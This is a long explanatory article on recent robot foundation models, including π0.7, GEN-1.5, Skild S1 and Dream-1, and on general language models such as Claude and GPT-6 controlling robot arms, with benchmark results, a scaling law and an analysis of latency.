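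π0.7 therefore trains with labels in its prompt. One gives the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. Annotators also rate the quality of each episode from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches in which the robot made a mistake, such as a failed grasp. When the robot is at work, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes, and for a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent of recorded episodes reached. On difficult tasks the system can go further by calculating the movements with and without the labels and exaggerating the difference. The poor recordings still contribute something, since they contain awkward situations that a careful demonstrator would never get into, and the robot may have to recover from them.

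To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted the laundry recordings by speed and quality. They trained separate models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of the recordings and on the full set, with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could lower performance without labels, but the labelled models kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. This matters for the cost of general-purpose robots because failures and mediocre attempts are much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations.

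With the labels, π0.7 could match specialist models on several difficult tasks. Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train separate models to make espresso, fold laundry and build cardboard boxes. π0.7 did all of these about as reliably without fine-tuning, and it was faster than the specialists at folding the harder laundry and building boxes. But its training data included recordings of robots running those specialist models, and a version trained without any recordings of earlier models did worse on every task.

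Labels specify how well to do a task, but an instruction can still leave out what the robot's hands need to do. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle. π0.7 can therefore also receive subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later from the front and wrist cameras. These images come from a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. Physical Intelligence built it by training BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image generator, on robot recordings and videos of people. Given the current images and the next step, the world model might generate a picture of the fridge with its door open and the gripper still on the handle.

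π0.7 receives pictures of the present and the near future, so it only has to predict the movements that lead from one to the other. It learned this so much faster than the full problem that the developers included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples. They also left out other parts of the prompt at random so that the model would work with whatever a user provides. Generating a new set of images takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Because the image generator was trained on far more pictures than any robot has recorded, subgoal images are another way to use knowledge from the web to guide the robot's movements.

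### Coaching a robot through an unfamiliar job

According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having collected any demonstrations of cooking with one. With only that instruction, the robot made several false starts and completed only part of the task. A later search of the training data found a few loosely related episodes, including two in which a robot closed an air fryer.

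Next, a person coached the robot through the job, telling it to grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato with the right hand, put it in and close the air fryer. This worked much better. The unfamiliar kitchen tasks had several stages and could take up to five minutes, but each spoken step was short and similar to things the robot had practised elsewhere. Coaching barely helped the company's earlier models, which could not follow the separate steps well enough.

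The coaching sessions also recorded what the cameras showed and what the coach said next. Physical Intelligence used these records to fine-tune a high-level policy, a model with the same architecture as π0.7 that outputs the next instruction as text. This policy then replaced the coach, and π0.7 carried out its instructions. The company tried this on five tasks, which also included toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker. The robot did roughly as well with the policy as it had with a live coach.

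In the air fryer test, π0.7 failed zero-shot, and success required coaching from a person and then fine-tuning on the coach's words. This counts against the strongest version of the builders' claim. The person supplied the plan, while π0.7 produced the movements to open, fill and close an appliance it had hardly encountered. That is generalization, but a narrower kind than working out how to use an air fryer.

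For an employer, coaching could still be a large improvement. Someone who knows the job could teach it by talking, without learning to operate the arms remotely, and nobody would have to record new movements. However, the high-level policy can only arrange steps that the robot can already carry out, so coaching will not help if no instruction produces a grip firm enough to open a jar.

### New short tasks and unusual instructions

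π0.7 could do shorter tasks without a coach. Ai and colleagues tested it on pressing down the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, wiping objects such as headphones with a cloth, and spinning things such as a desk fan. The company had not collected robot data for any of these tasks. Across their tests, π0.7 typically succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the task, or the combination of task and robot, was new, and often more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks from its training.

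A robot can seem to follow an instruction when it is only doing what it usually does in that kind of scene. If every recording of a dirty table shows dishes going into one bin and rubbish into another, a model can clear the table correctly without using the instruction. To test for this, Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the dishes in the rubbish bin and the rubbish in the dish bin. In another test, they told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all of their recordings of that task showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

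π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both, although it needed subgoal images for the food task. Habit alone would have produced the wrong result, so these tests are better evidence that the instruction controls the robot than a correctly cleared table would be. π0.7 also beat the older models on indirect requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, while all of them could handle "pick up the spoon".

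Ai and colleagues trained two versions of π0.7 on the same amount of data, one without the fifth of the data that contained the greatest variety of tasks and the other without a fifth chosen at random. On the unfamiliar short tasks they tried, the version without the most varied data did far worse, while the other still did well. Variety therefore matters apart from quantity, as one would expect from Vedder's argument about the web.

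Part of the drop may come from losing near-copies of the test tasks rather than from losing variety, since the most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain something close to pressing a plunger or wiping headphones. The experiment also doesn't show how much further variety would help, which a company would need to know before paying for ten times as many recordings.

Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset is so large that they cannot say for certain which tasks were new to π0.7, because a similar movement may appear under another label or in the middle of another job. They reply that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of compositional generalization, and that a user who can ask for a task benefits either way. That is a good answer for a user whose tasks consist of familiar pieces, but it is less helpful for predicting whether a robot could do almost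 any job, because that depends on how many jobs include a piece the robot has not learned.

### Moving a skill to a different robot

Building a general-purpose robot would be much cheaper if a skill recorded on one machine also worked on others. But the same command can produce different movements in different robots. Turning an elbow by 30 degrees moves the end of a 30-centimetre forearm about 16 centimetres, and the end of a 60-centimetre forearm about 31. As Shorinwa notes in *CLAP* (2026), command formats also vary sharply between robots, and videos of people usually contain no commands.

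Physical Intelligence tested this with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier than the arms it had used to record most of its data. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e, but no laundry. People operating the smaller robot usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead gripped the shirt from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

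The company compared π0.7 with ten of its most experienced teleoperators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots. They had extensive experience with the smaller robot but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no practice beforehand. Every shirt started flat on the table, and an attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points, three for the separate folds and three for the quality of the result.

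| | Full success | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten teleoperators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

With about 30 human attempts, chance could shift the operators' success rate by some 14 percentage points in either direction, so the result shows only that the robot and the operators had roughly similar success rates. (Exactly 30 pass-or-fail attempts cannot give 80.6 per cent, so either the number of attempts or the percentage must be slightly off.) The comparison also favours the robot, because the operators were using an awkward machine for a job they had never done with it. They would probably have improved after an hour, and any of them could have folded the shirt by hand. The test does show that the skill transferred to a very different pair of arms without any recordings of those arms folding laundry.

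Models adapted more easily to smaller changes in the robot's body. Even π0.5 could set a table on a robot that had no recordings of the task, provided that several other kinds of robot had been recorded doing it. The older models did worse than π0.7 when the new body required a new method. In one test, people had recorded a two-armed robot putting shirts into a grocery bag, with one arm holding the bag open. π0.7 had to do this with a single UR5e arm, and it used the arm's longer reach to drop the shirts in from above.

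The start-up Dream Labs went further in October 2026 with Dream-1. According to the company's *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the model can control two-armed robots for which it has no training data, whereas π0.7 had already trained on the UR5e. Its examples include the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. Dream-1 is a world-action model, a type that *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes as coupling the prediction of future events with robot control. Such a model learns to predict video and movements together, while π0.7 uses a separate image generator to draw occasional subgoals.

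Dream-1 also accommodates different robot bodies by specifying where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, while the robot's own software works out the joint angles. Robots with different arms can therefore use the same output format. However, 吕 points out in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (2026) that Dream-1 does not plan the arm's whole path, so it can fail near obstacles or when a joint reaches its limit. It is unclear how much the common format contributes. Ai and colleagues found no clear advantage when they tried gripper positions instead of joint angles with their earlier models.

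In tests that Dream Labs published, Dream-1 scored an average of 59 per cent per task. 吕 cautions that this benchmark score is not a success rate in a real factory or home. The model works only with two-armed robots that have simple pincer-like grippers, so it does not cover walking or hands with fingers. Within that range, Dream Labs makes a bolder claim than Physical Intelligence does, but gives less detailed evidence.

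Other companies use "zero-shot" for a different achievement. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robotics company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots, on 17 September 2026. In 30 homes where Figure had collected no data, the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, completing the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. The rooms were new, but *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) explains that Figure had trained the model on these kinds of task and tested it on its own robot. The same system without data from people's daily lives succeeded in only 8 or 9 per cent of trials, so the result is strong evidence that such data help robots cope with unfamiliar homes, but little evidence about how they would cope with unfamiliar jobs or bodies.

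The products on sale also suggest that zero-shot control still cannot handle some tasks, so customers need fine-tuning. Dream Labs offers to fine-tune Dream-1 on a few demonstrations when it cannot do a customer's task unaided. Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers in October with *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which describes a service that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots, fine-tune a model on them and then run it. The company says that its latest model needs less data for fine-tuning than before.

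## Robots that copy a task from one demonstration

Fine-tuning requires time and recordings from the customer for every new job. A robot that needed only one demonstration would be much cheaper to deploy, and in August 2026 Generalist AI released a model that can learn some short tasks this way. Generalist built three models, GEN-0, GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, on the bet that physical skill, like skill with language, improves predictably as a model gets more data and computing power. It had not set out to build a robot that learns from one demonstration.

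### A scaling law for movement

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, computing power or parameters that went into it. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company gave one for robots:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, the broad first stage of training. L is the model's error in predicting the next recorded movement in a particular kind of job, after fine-tuning on that job. The company fits the constants D_c and α to its measurements.

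Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^−α. If α were 0.1, each doubling would cut the error by about 7 per cent, and halving the error would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much data. If α were 0.5, four times as much data would halve it. Whether a company can afford to improve its robots by recording more data therefore depends on α.

To find the law, Generalist took versions of GEN-0 pretrained on different amounts of data and fine-tuned each on the same 16 sets of tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data lowered the error on all 16. The company now uses the formula to forecast how much data a customer's job will need.

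The error cannot fall to zero, even with unlimited data, because movements, like text, are never fully predictable. For example, two people may hang up the same shirt in different ways. The formula does allow the error to reach zero, so although it summarizes the range that Generalist measured, forecasts far beyond that range may be too optimistic.

Customers also care about whether a robot finishes the job, not about its prediction error. A plug that misses the socket by 4 or even 2 millimetres fails, but one that is off by half a millimetre may slide in. The success rate can therefore stay flat for a long time while error falls steadily, then rise suddenly. Generalist tested the link between prediction error and success in blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining data raised success rates after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The highest success rates, up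 to 99 per cent, required both the full pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task recordings.

A version of the model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist notes that researchers had seen language models stop improving at around 10 million parameters, and connects the difference with Moravec's paradox, the idea that perception and dexterity may need more computation than abstract reasoning. But the two kinds of model learn from different data and are scored by different measures of error, so the comparison is only suggestive.

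### Recording people's hands at work

Generalist trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when it announced GEN-1, it had more than half a million hours. Nearly all robot developers complain that data is scarce, and Generalist avoided the shortage by recording people instead of robots.

The people wear "data hands", the company's name for what Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes as pincers that capture small movements and images. *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the approach to the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a design from Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute. A person washes dishes or picks things up with a handheld gripper that resembles the robot's and has a camera attached.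 Software then works out from the recording how the gripper moved. Like teleoperation, this produces images paired with movements, but it doesn't require a robot.

The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, points out that people feel an object's resistance through such a gripper and, after brief practice, can do many tasks at almost their natural pace. Teleoperators usually lack that feedback and work more slowly. But a human arm moves differently from a robot arm, and a gripper is clumsier than a bare hand. Generalist's gripper has a single joint, so recordings made with it cannot teach a robot to roll a screw between its fingers.

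GEN-1's pretraining contained no robot data. For each task, Generalist then added about an hour of robot recordings, during which the model had to adapt to both the task and the robot's body. That was enough for it to master several simple tasks, though Generalist acknowledges that others did not reach the same level. Samantha Castellanos, an engineer at the company, told Mitchell that fitting GEN-1 with new tools, such as a peeler, took between 2 and 80 hours of human recordings per tool, plus 4 to 80 minutes on the robot. With four minutes of robot data, GEN-1 could work a tape dispenser up to ten times in a row.

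NVIDIA has since found independent support for learning from people. 易玉琴 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that the company's robot model GR00T 2, presented in November, trained on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video. In a controlled comparison, increasing the amount of human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50 to 70 per cent.

### A demonstration in the prompt

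GEN-1.5's pretraining had lasted more than eight months by August 2026. During pretraining, the developers began testing how little fine-tuning the model needed for a new task. They found that hundreds of gradient steps were enough, then tens, then one, and they wondered whether the model could do a new task without any fine-tuning.

To demonstrate a task, such as unzipping a pencil pouch, a person does it once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. An operator then drags the recording of the images and movements into the model's context, the input it can use at one time. The context holds 30 seconds, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's own recent observations, the oldest of which drop out as new ones arrive. The model then starts producing 100 movements per second for the robot.

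The pouch is now somewhere else, so replaying the recorded movements would close the gripper on empty air. The model has to work out the person's goal from the demonstration, then find movements that achieve it from the new starting position. This is in-context learning, so the model's parameters don't change.

Generalist AI tested GEN-1.5 on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet:

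| Preparation for each task | Gradient steps | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in the context | 0 | 59% |
| Five minutes of recordings, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% |

Success rates varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in each condition. On one task, a single gradient step on one minute of recordings gave a success rate of 66.5 per cent.

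The company calls the second result "few-shot" learning and compares both results with those of GPT-3, which averaged about 45 per cent on language tasks with one example and 65 per cent with about a hundred. The comparison holds only for the first result, because GPT-3 learned from its prompt alone, while GEN-1.5 achieved the second result, 83 per cent, through a little fine-tuning.

The demonstration may also have contributed nothing to some of the 59 per cent. A robot that has learned from people opening jars may open a closed jar without being shown what to do. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded on average in 40 per cent of attempts with no demonstration, and in 95 per cent after five demonstrations of each task. To measure what a demonstration adds, a developer has to run the same model on the same objects without one. An even better test would use a scene in which two different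 actions are plausible, so that the robot would need the demonstration to choose the right one.

### Choosing a skill or building one

Robot models have typically needed tens of thousands of gradient steps to learn a new task. The ten steps in Generalist's experiment changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15 per cent. If θ is the list of parameters before fine-tuning and θ′ the list afterwards, a natural way to define such a percentage is

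‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖ < 0.0015,

where the bars mean the length of the list treated as a vector. Generalist AI concludes that fine-tuning mostly rearranges knowledge the model already has. On this view, GEN-1.5 can already grip, twist and pull, and the ten steps make it more likely to combine these in the way the task requires.

The percentage alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because many tiny changes can add up. For example, an output might be the sum of a million terms, each a parameter times an input, where every parameter and input is either 1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, most terms cancel and the total is typically around 1,000 in size. Shifting every parameter by 0.0015 in the direction that raises the total adds 0.0015 to each term and 1,500 to the total, which is more than its usual size. Gradient steps coordinate parameter changes in this way, so a change of 0.15 per cent could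 alter a robot's behaviour a great deal.

Two other facts make the company's interpretation more convincing. Five minutes of recordings contain far too little information to teach grasping from scratch. In the one-demonstration test, the parameters did not change, so whatever physical skill the robot showed must have been in them already. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* similarly argues that a few seconds of demonstration can tell the model what to do now, but cannot teach it how to grasp and control objects. Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

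This limits what one-shot learning can do for a general-purpose robot. A demonstration can only prompt the robot to use skills it learned in pretraining, so the range of jobs it can pick up in seconds still depends on what people did during those hundreds of thousands of recorded hours.

### Chained tasks, simulated lessons and a banana

The developers also put two separate recordings into the context together, one of a person unzipping a pouch and one of the same person taking money out of it. GEN-1.5 did one task and then the other, adding movements in between, such as changing its grip, that appeared in neither recording. A user could in principle assemble a longer job from a small library of such clips. But errors would accumulate. If each part succeeded 59 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

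GEN-1.5 could also work from a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, although its pretraining included no simulated data. The recording could prompt the real robot to do the task with objects of different sizes in different places. In some cases the robot could also copy a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras.

For GEN-1.5's most widely noticed feat, the developers fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When they then gave the robot a banana, it used that to sweep the block into the bowl. When they gave it a dustpan, it got the block onto the dustpan, lifted the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl. The fine-tuning data contained no dustpan, and the company found no similar use of one when it searched its pretraining data.

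Using the banana as a brush requires only a small adjustment, since both are long objects that can push a block. Using the dustpan is more impressive because copying the sweeping movement would not have lifted the block. This suggests that the model had learned the goal of getting the block into the bowl and could achieve it with a different movement. But the evidence consists of selected videos, which don't show how often the robot fails.

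| What the robot did | What it had been given | Did its parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unzipped a pouch and took out the money | Two separate demonstrations in the context | No |
| Did a real task after a simulated lesson | One simulated demonstration in the context | No |
| Swept with a banana, lifted with a dustpan | Five minutes of sweeping with a brush | Yes |
| Took away a sheet of paper covering the bowl | Five minutes of putting a block into an uncovered bowl | Yes, in one gradient step |

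Generalist AI found that the model improvised more after fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because it stayed closer to the broad range of behaviour it learned in pretraining. Improvising is useful when something unexpected blocks the way, but customers do not always want it. For example, models that had learned only to put one block into one bowl sometimes started sorting blocks by colour. The company had already warned when it announced GEN-1 that improvising could be a liability in a robot, because a robot's actions have physical consequences.

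### Longer tasks and an outside view

Generalist describes its ten tasks as simple and short, their success rates as modest, and skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. Before GEN-1.5, *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced a robot model that learned from its prompt and could do new tasks after receiving recordings of them. Generalist claims only that GEN-1.5 does this across a much wider range of skills.

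In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) argues that the new models could change how people use robots, because verbal instructions leave out too much detail. "Put away the groceries" does not specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face, but a demonstration does. If one demonstration is enough, someone with no training in robotics can teach a robot, which Paxton considers the essence of a "GPT moment". He adds that in-context learning does not seem to arise naturally in robot models and that developers often have to train for it. GEN-1.5 looks like an exception, since its pretraining used only continuous stretches of activity and never a demonstration followed by an attempt.

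Skild AI, a competitor of Generalist, trained its model, S1, to copy a task from one demonstration. In *Introducing S1* (August 2026), the company argues that other work on in-context learning, including Generalist's, mostly covers tasks that are short or already present in pretraining. S1 watches one video of a person and then attempts jobs lasting up to ten minutes, such as potting a plant or making pancakes, which Skild says were absent from its training. For the plant, the robot made its first attempt 11 minutes after recording began.

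Skild also trained two versions of a model on the same data with the same computing power, and prompted one with a video and the other with words. After 100,000 hours of data, the video version completed 66 per cent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks and the language version completed 9 per cent. On familiar tasks with 1,000 hours of data, the language version had done better, by 53 per cent to 43. The advantage of demonstrations therefore appeared only with more data, and mainly on unfamiliar tasks. π0.7 did much better than 9 per cent on short unfamiliar tasks when prompted with language, so the size of the gap probably depends on the tasks and on how well a developer builds the language version.

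The 66 per cent is the share of individual steps that succeeded, and a person stepped in after failures so the robot could attempt the rest. If a job had five steps and each succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would finish the job unaided about one time in eight. Skild estimates that the language version would need fine-tuning on roughly 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's performance after one. The fine-tuned model reached 86 per cent with 2,000 demonstrations, so an employer who needs a robot to do the same job for years would still have good reason to pay for the recordings.

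## Language models that control robots directly

π0.7, GEN-1.5 and S1 all learned to move from recordings of physical work. Some researchers now think that a general-purpose robot may not need a specialized model at all. They connect a general model, such as Claude or GPT-6, to a robot's cameras and motors and let it work out the movements itself. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares such a model to a puppeteer. It would run in a data centre and might operate a car as easily as a factory arm, and the makers of those machines would only need to give it access to their sensors and controls. New abilities could then spread to many kinds of robot at once, whereas today engineers fit a model to each kind.

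### From choosing skills to moving the arm

At first, language models chose among skills that a robot already had. For each skill, Google's SayCan (2022) multiplied the language model's estimate that the skill was a useful next step by an estimate of the robot's chance of succeeding at it in its current situation. If a user wants a spill cleaned up and no sponge is in sight, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "find a sponge" 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. In Code as Policies, another Google project, the language model wrote a short program that called ready-made functions for recognizing objects and moving the arm. In August 2025, Anthropic's Project Fetch tested how much Claude could help employees who were not robotics experts work with a robot dog. Of the two teams, the one with access to Claude Opus 4.1 got more done and worked faster. *Project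 Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Opus 4.7 working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

Language models did badly when they had to produce a robot's movements themselves. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues let several models steer the gripper of a simulated arm in a kitchen. The best completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks, and many completed none. The models did far better when they supervised a VLA, but the pair still did worse than the VLA on its own. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the VLA could not do alone.

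These results fitted a common view, which Isola describes, that language models could plan for robots but were too slow, and too weak at spatial and physical reasoning, to take full control.

### The RoboDojo results

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". 易玉琴 reports in a separate article that Fable averaged 64.9 per cent on the RoboDojo Sim test, against 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and did better than most specialized robot models. DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026) gives the same score for Fable 5.2 and 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

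Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, describe the test. A simulated robot with two arms attempts 42 tasks in five categories: generalization, memory, long tasks, precision and open-ended instructions. In one memory task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot has to pick a matching one from those that follow. In the generalization tasks, up to 25 irrelevant objects can clutter the table. The leaderboard averages the success rates within each category and then averages the five results:

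score = (G + M + L + P + O) / 5.

Since there are 12 generalization tasks and only 6 memory tasks, each memory task counts twice as much as each generalization task.

| System | Score on RoboDojo Sim |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, without practice | 26.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.9% |
| Q0-Preview, top of the public leaderboard on 6 November | 68.9% |
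| Claude Opus 5.5, after practising each task | 84.1% |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and Q0-Preview come from *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026). The researchers let Opus practise each task up to 48 times, with the objects laid out differently from the final test. Opus could keep notes and code between attempts, but its parameters did not change. Practice made more difference than any gap between the models in the table, so two scores are comparable only if both systems had the same chance to practise.

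Bagherieh and colleagues took the model's input setup from the public leaderboard's entry for Astra. The model received colour images from a camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, but no depth measurements. It also received a written "recipe" for each task, which described the scene and the scoring rules. The simulation paused while the model reasoned. DoNews notes that Fable also had to read the scene from camera images, but gives no figure for how often it acted and does not describe the software that connected it to the arms.

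That software can matter as much as the model. NVIDIA's Astranomy system prompts a model for one small movement at a time and does not let it run code. On 30 tasks from RoboLab, another simulated test, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25.3 per cent of attempts with Astranomy and 84.7 per cent with Apple's software. Some of the 35-point gap between Fable and Astra could therefore come from how each was connected. The rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is better evidence of progress, if Anthropic tested both the same way.

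易玉琴 also reports that Fable has turned bottle caps, solved a Rubik's cube and drawn pictures with real robots, in some cases without training for the task. Demonstrations like these show that a model can do a task once, but Apple's repeated trials on real arms are better evidence of how often a model succeeds.

### How a general model moves an arm

Bagherieh and colleagues connected Opus 5.5 to an arm with seven joints through a harness, a program that passes information and commands between a model and a robot. The model reads the instruction, requests camera images and writes Python code that locates the objects and produces a short list of waypoints. Each waypoint specifies the gripper's position and orientation, when it should get there and whether it should be open or closed. The harness rejects any movement that is too fast or out of reach. Otherwise it fills in the path between the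 waypoints, calculates the joint angles and sends them to the motors. After the movement, the model looks at new images and plans the next one.

The harness fills in the gripper's position with the formula

p = p₁ + σ(u) × (p₂ − p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are neighbouring waypoints and u rises steadily from 0 to 1 on the way from one to the other. The function σ makes the arm start and stop gently, and its usual form is σ(u) = 10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵. If the gripper has two seconds to move 10 centimetres, it covers only about 1 centimetre in the first half-second and 4 in the next. The robot in RoboDojo takes 25 commands a second, so this single decision by the model becomes 50 commands.

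The basic harness has no ready-made skills for grasping, pushing or placing. When Bagherieh and colleagues added routines for grasping and placing, the weakest of their 13 models gained 17.6 percentage points in simulation, but the four strongest lost up to 7.5 points. A failed routine reported only that it had failed, while a strong model making its own attempt could see what had gone wrong and correct it. Routines that engineers once had to provide now make the best general models perform worse, at least for these fairly simple skills.

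The group then compared Opus with π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model, on real robot arms. Each system attempted 12 tasks nine times.

| | Successes in 108 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 104 | 280 seconds, of which 211 were reasoning |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

All three systems put a cube and a banana into a bowl every time, although Opus took three minutes and the others half a minute or less. The specialized models fell behind when the robot had to interpret an instruction or improvise. Only Opus could use a spatula to push four cubes into a straight row. In another task, Opus had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grip. Opus slid the plate against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

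The comparison favours Opus in some ways. Opus could restart the arm after a collision, whereas the same error ended a trial for the other two systems. Without restarts, Opus still succeeded 94 times. The researchers also chose the tasks, and π0.5 dates from 2025, so Opus might have a smaller lead over newer robot models. Opus also had some prior exposure to robotics. Berman and colleagues point out that standard control exercises are common in the text that language models learn from, which is partly why they invented a pinball game. Every model they tested played it badly when it had to operate the flippers directly.

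Good judgement in text does not always carry over to controlling a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke mistakes, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use.

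### Seconds to decide, milliseconds to react

Berman and colleagues estimate that a robot with legs needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. The models they tested could produce only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. GEN-1.5 sends its robot 100 movement commands a second. A robot hand that needed commands at that rate would need 250 to 500 of them in the time the tested models take to produce one.

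Simple software can supply many of those commands, as Apple's harness does. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to send a pair of arms 30 commands a second, and then only had to plan the next one to three seconds of movement. But a plan made in advance takes no account of what happens after it starts. Suppose a model plans two seconds of movement and needs five seconds to think about the next. If a glass starts to slip just after the arm sets off, almost seven seconds may pass before the robot does anything about it. A falling object drops a distance of

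d = ½ × g × t²,

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. After 10 milliseconds the glass has dropped half a millimetre, and a fast controller could still tighten the grip. From a worktop 90 centimetres high, it reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds.

A slow model could do so well in Apple's trials because the cubes and bowls on the table did not move by themselves. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly involved static scenes.

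Models will get faster. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, but the same improvement would only raise 0.4 decisions a second to 1, and balancing requires 83. Bagherieh and colleagues hope a longer trend will close the gap, citing estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year. If speed improved at the same rate, a gap of 200 to 400 times would close in two to three years. However, lower costs don't necessarily mean faster responses, and a robot that depends on a distant data centre also has to wait for the internet connection.

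A model can also write a robot's programs in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a team used Opus 5.5 to develop programs for eight tasks, then ran them on a two-armed robot with the model switched off. The programs worked in 92 per cent of trials. Like a factory arm's program, each can fail in unanticipated situations, but a model can now write another for the next job.

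### A slow planner and a fast partner

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA avoid the delay by dividing the work between two models. At Google, the reasoning model is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present as an advance in understanding video, directing tools and coordinating several robots. Its partner is a VLA, Gemini Robotics 2. In NVIDIA's system, as 易玉琴 describes it, a general reasoning model plans and checks while GR00T 2 controls the body. If a user tells such a robot to clear the table, the work goes roughly like this:

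1. The reasoning model studies the camera images and divides the job into steps, such as "put the mug in the dishwasher".
2. It sends the VLA one step as text.
3. The VLA turns the text and a stream of new images into movements, many times a second, without waiting for the reasoning model.
4. Every few seconds, the reasoning model looks at recent images. If the mug is in the rack, it sends the next step. If the mug has tipped over on the table, it repeats the instruction or changes the plan.

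π0.7 used a simpler version of this arrangement when a high-level policy replaced its human coach. At 50 commands a second, the VLA can send 250 while the reasoning model spends five seconds checking the mug, and it can adjust its grip throughout.

Like π0.7's high-level policy, the planner can use only the VLA's skills. In one of Apple's simulated tasks, a pomegranate was too wide for the gripper. The general model controlled the arm directly, so it could press the fruit against the wall of a crate and roll it up and over the rim. A planner that can only send text would have needed a VLA that could follow such an unusual instruction.

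Early trials with Astra support keeping a specialized model to control the robot's movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot combined Astra with π0.5 and reached 48 per cent on part of RoboDojo. Working alone, Astra struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers when moving an object within the hand. Galbot concludes that Astra is better at making decisions about a task than at physical control. The VICTR researchers reached a similar conclusion from their pilot study. Both groups worked with Astra, though, and Fable's reported score on RoboDojo is more than twice as high.

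### Whether robots still need their own models

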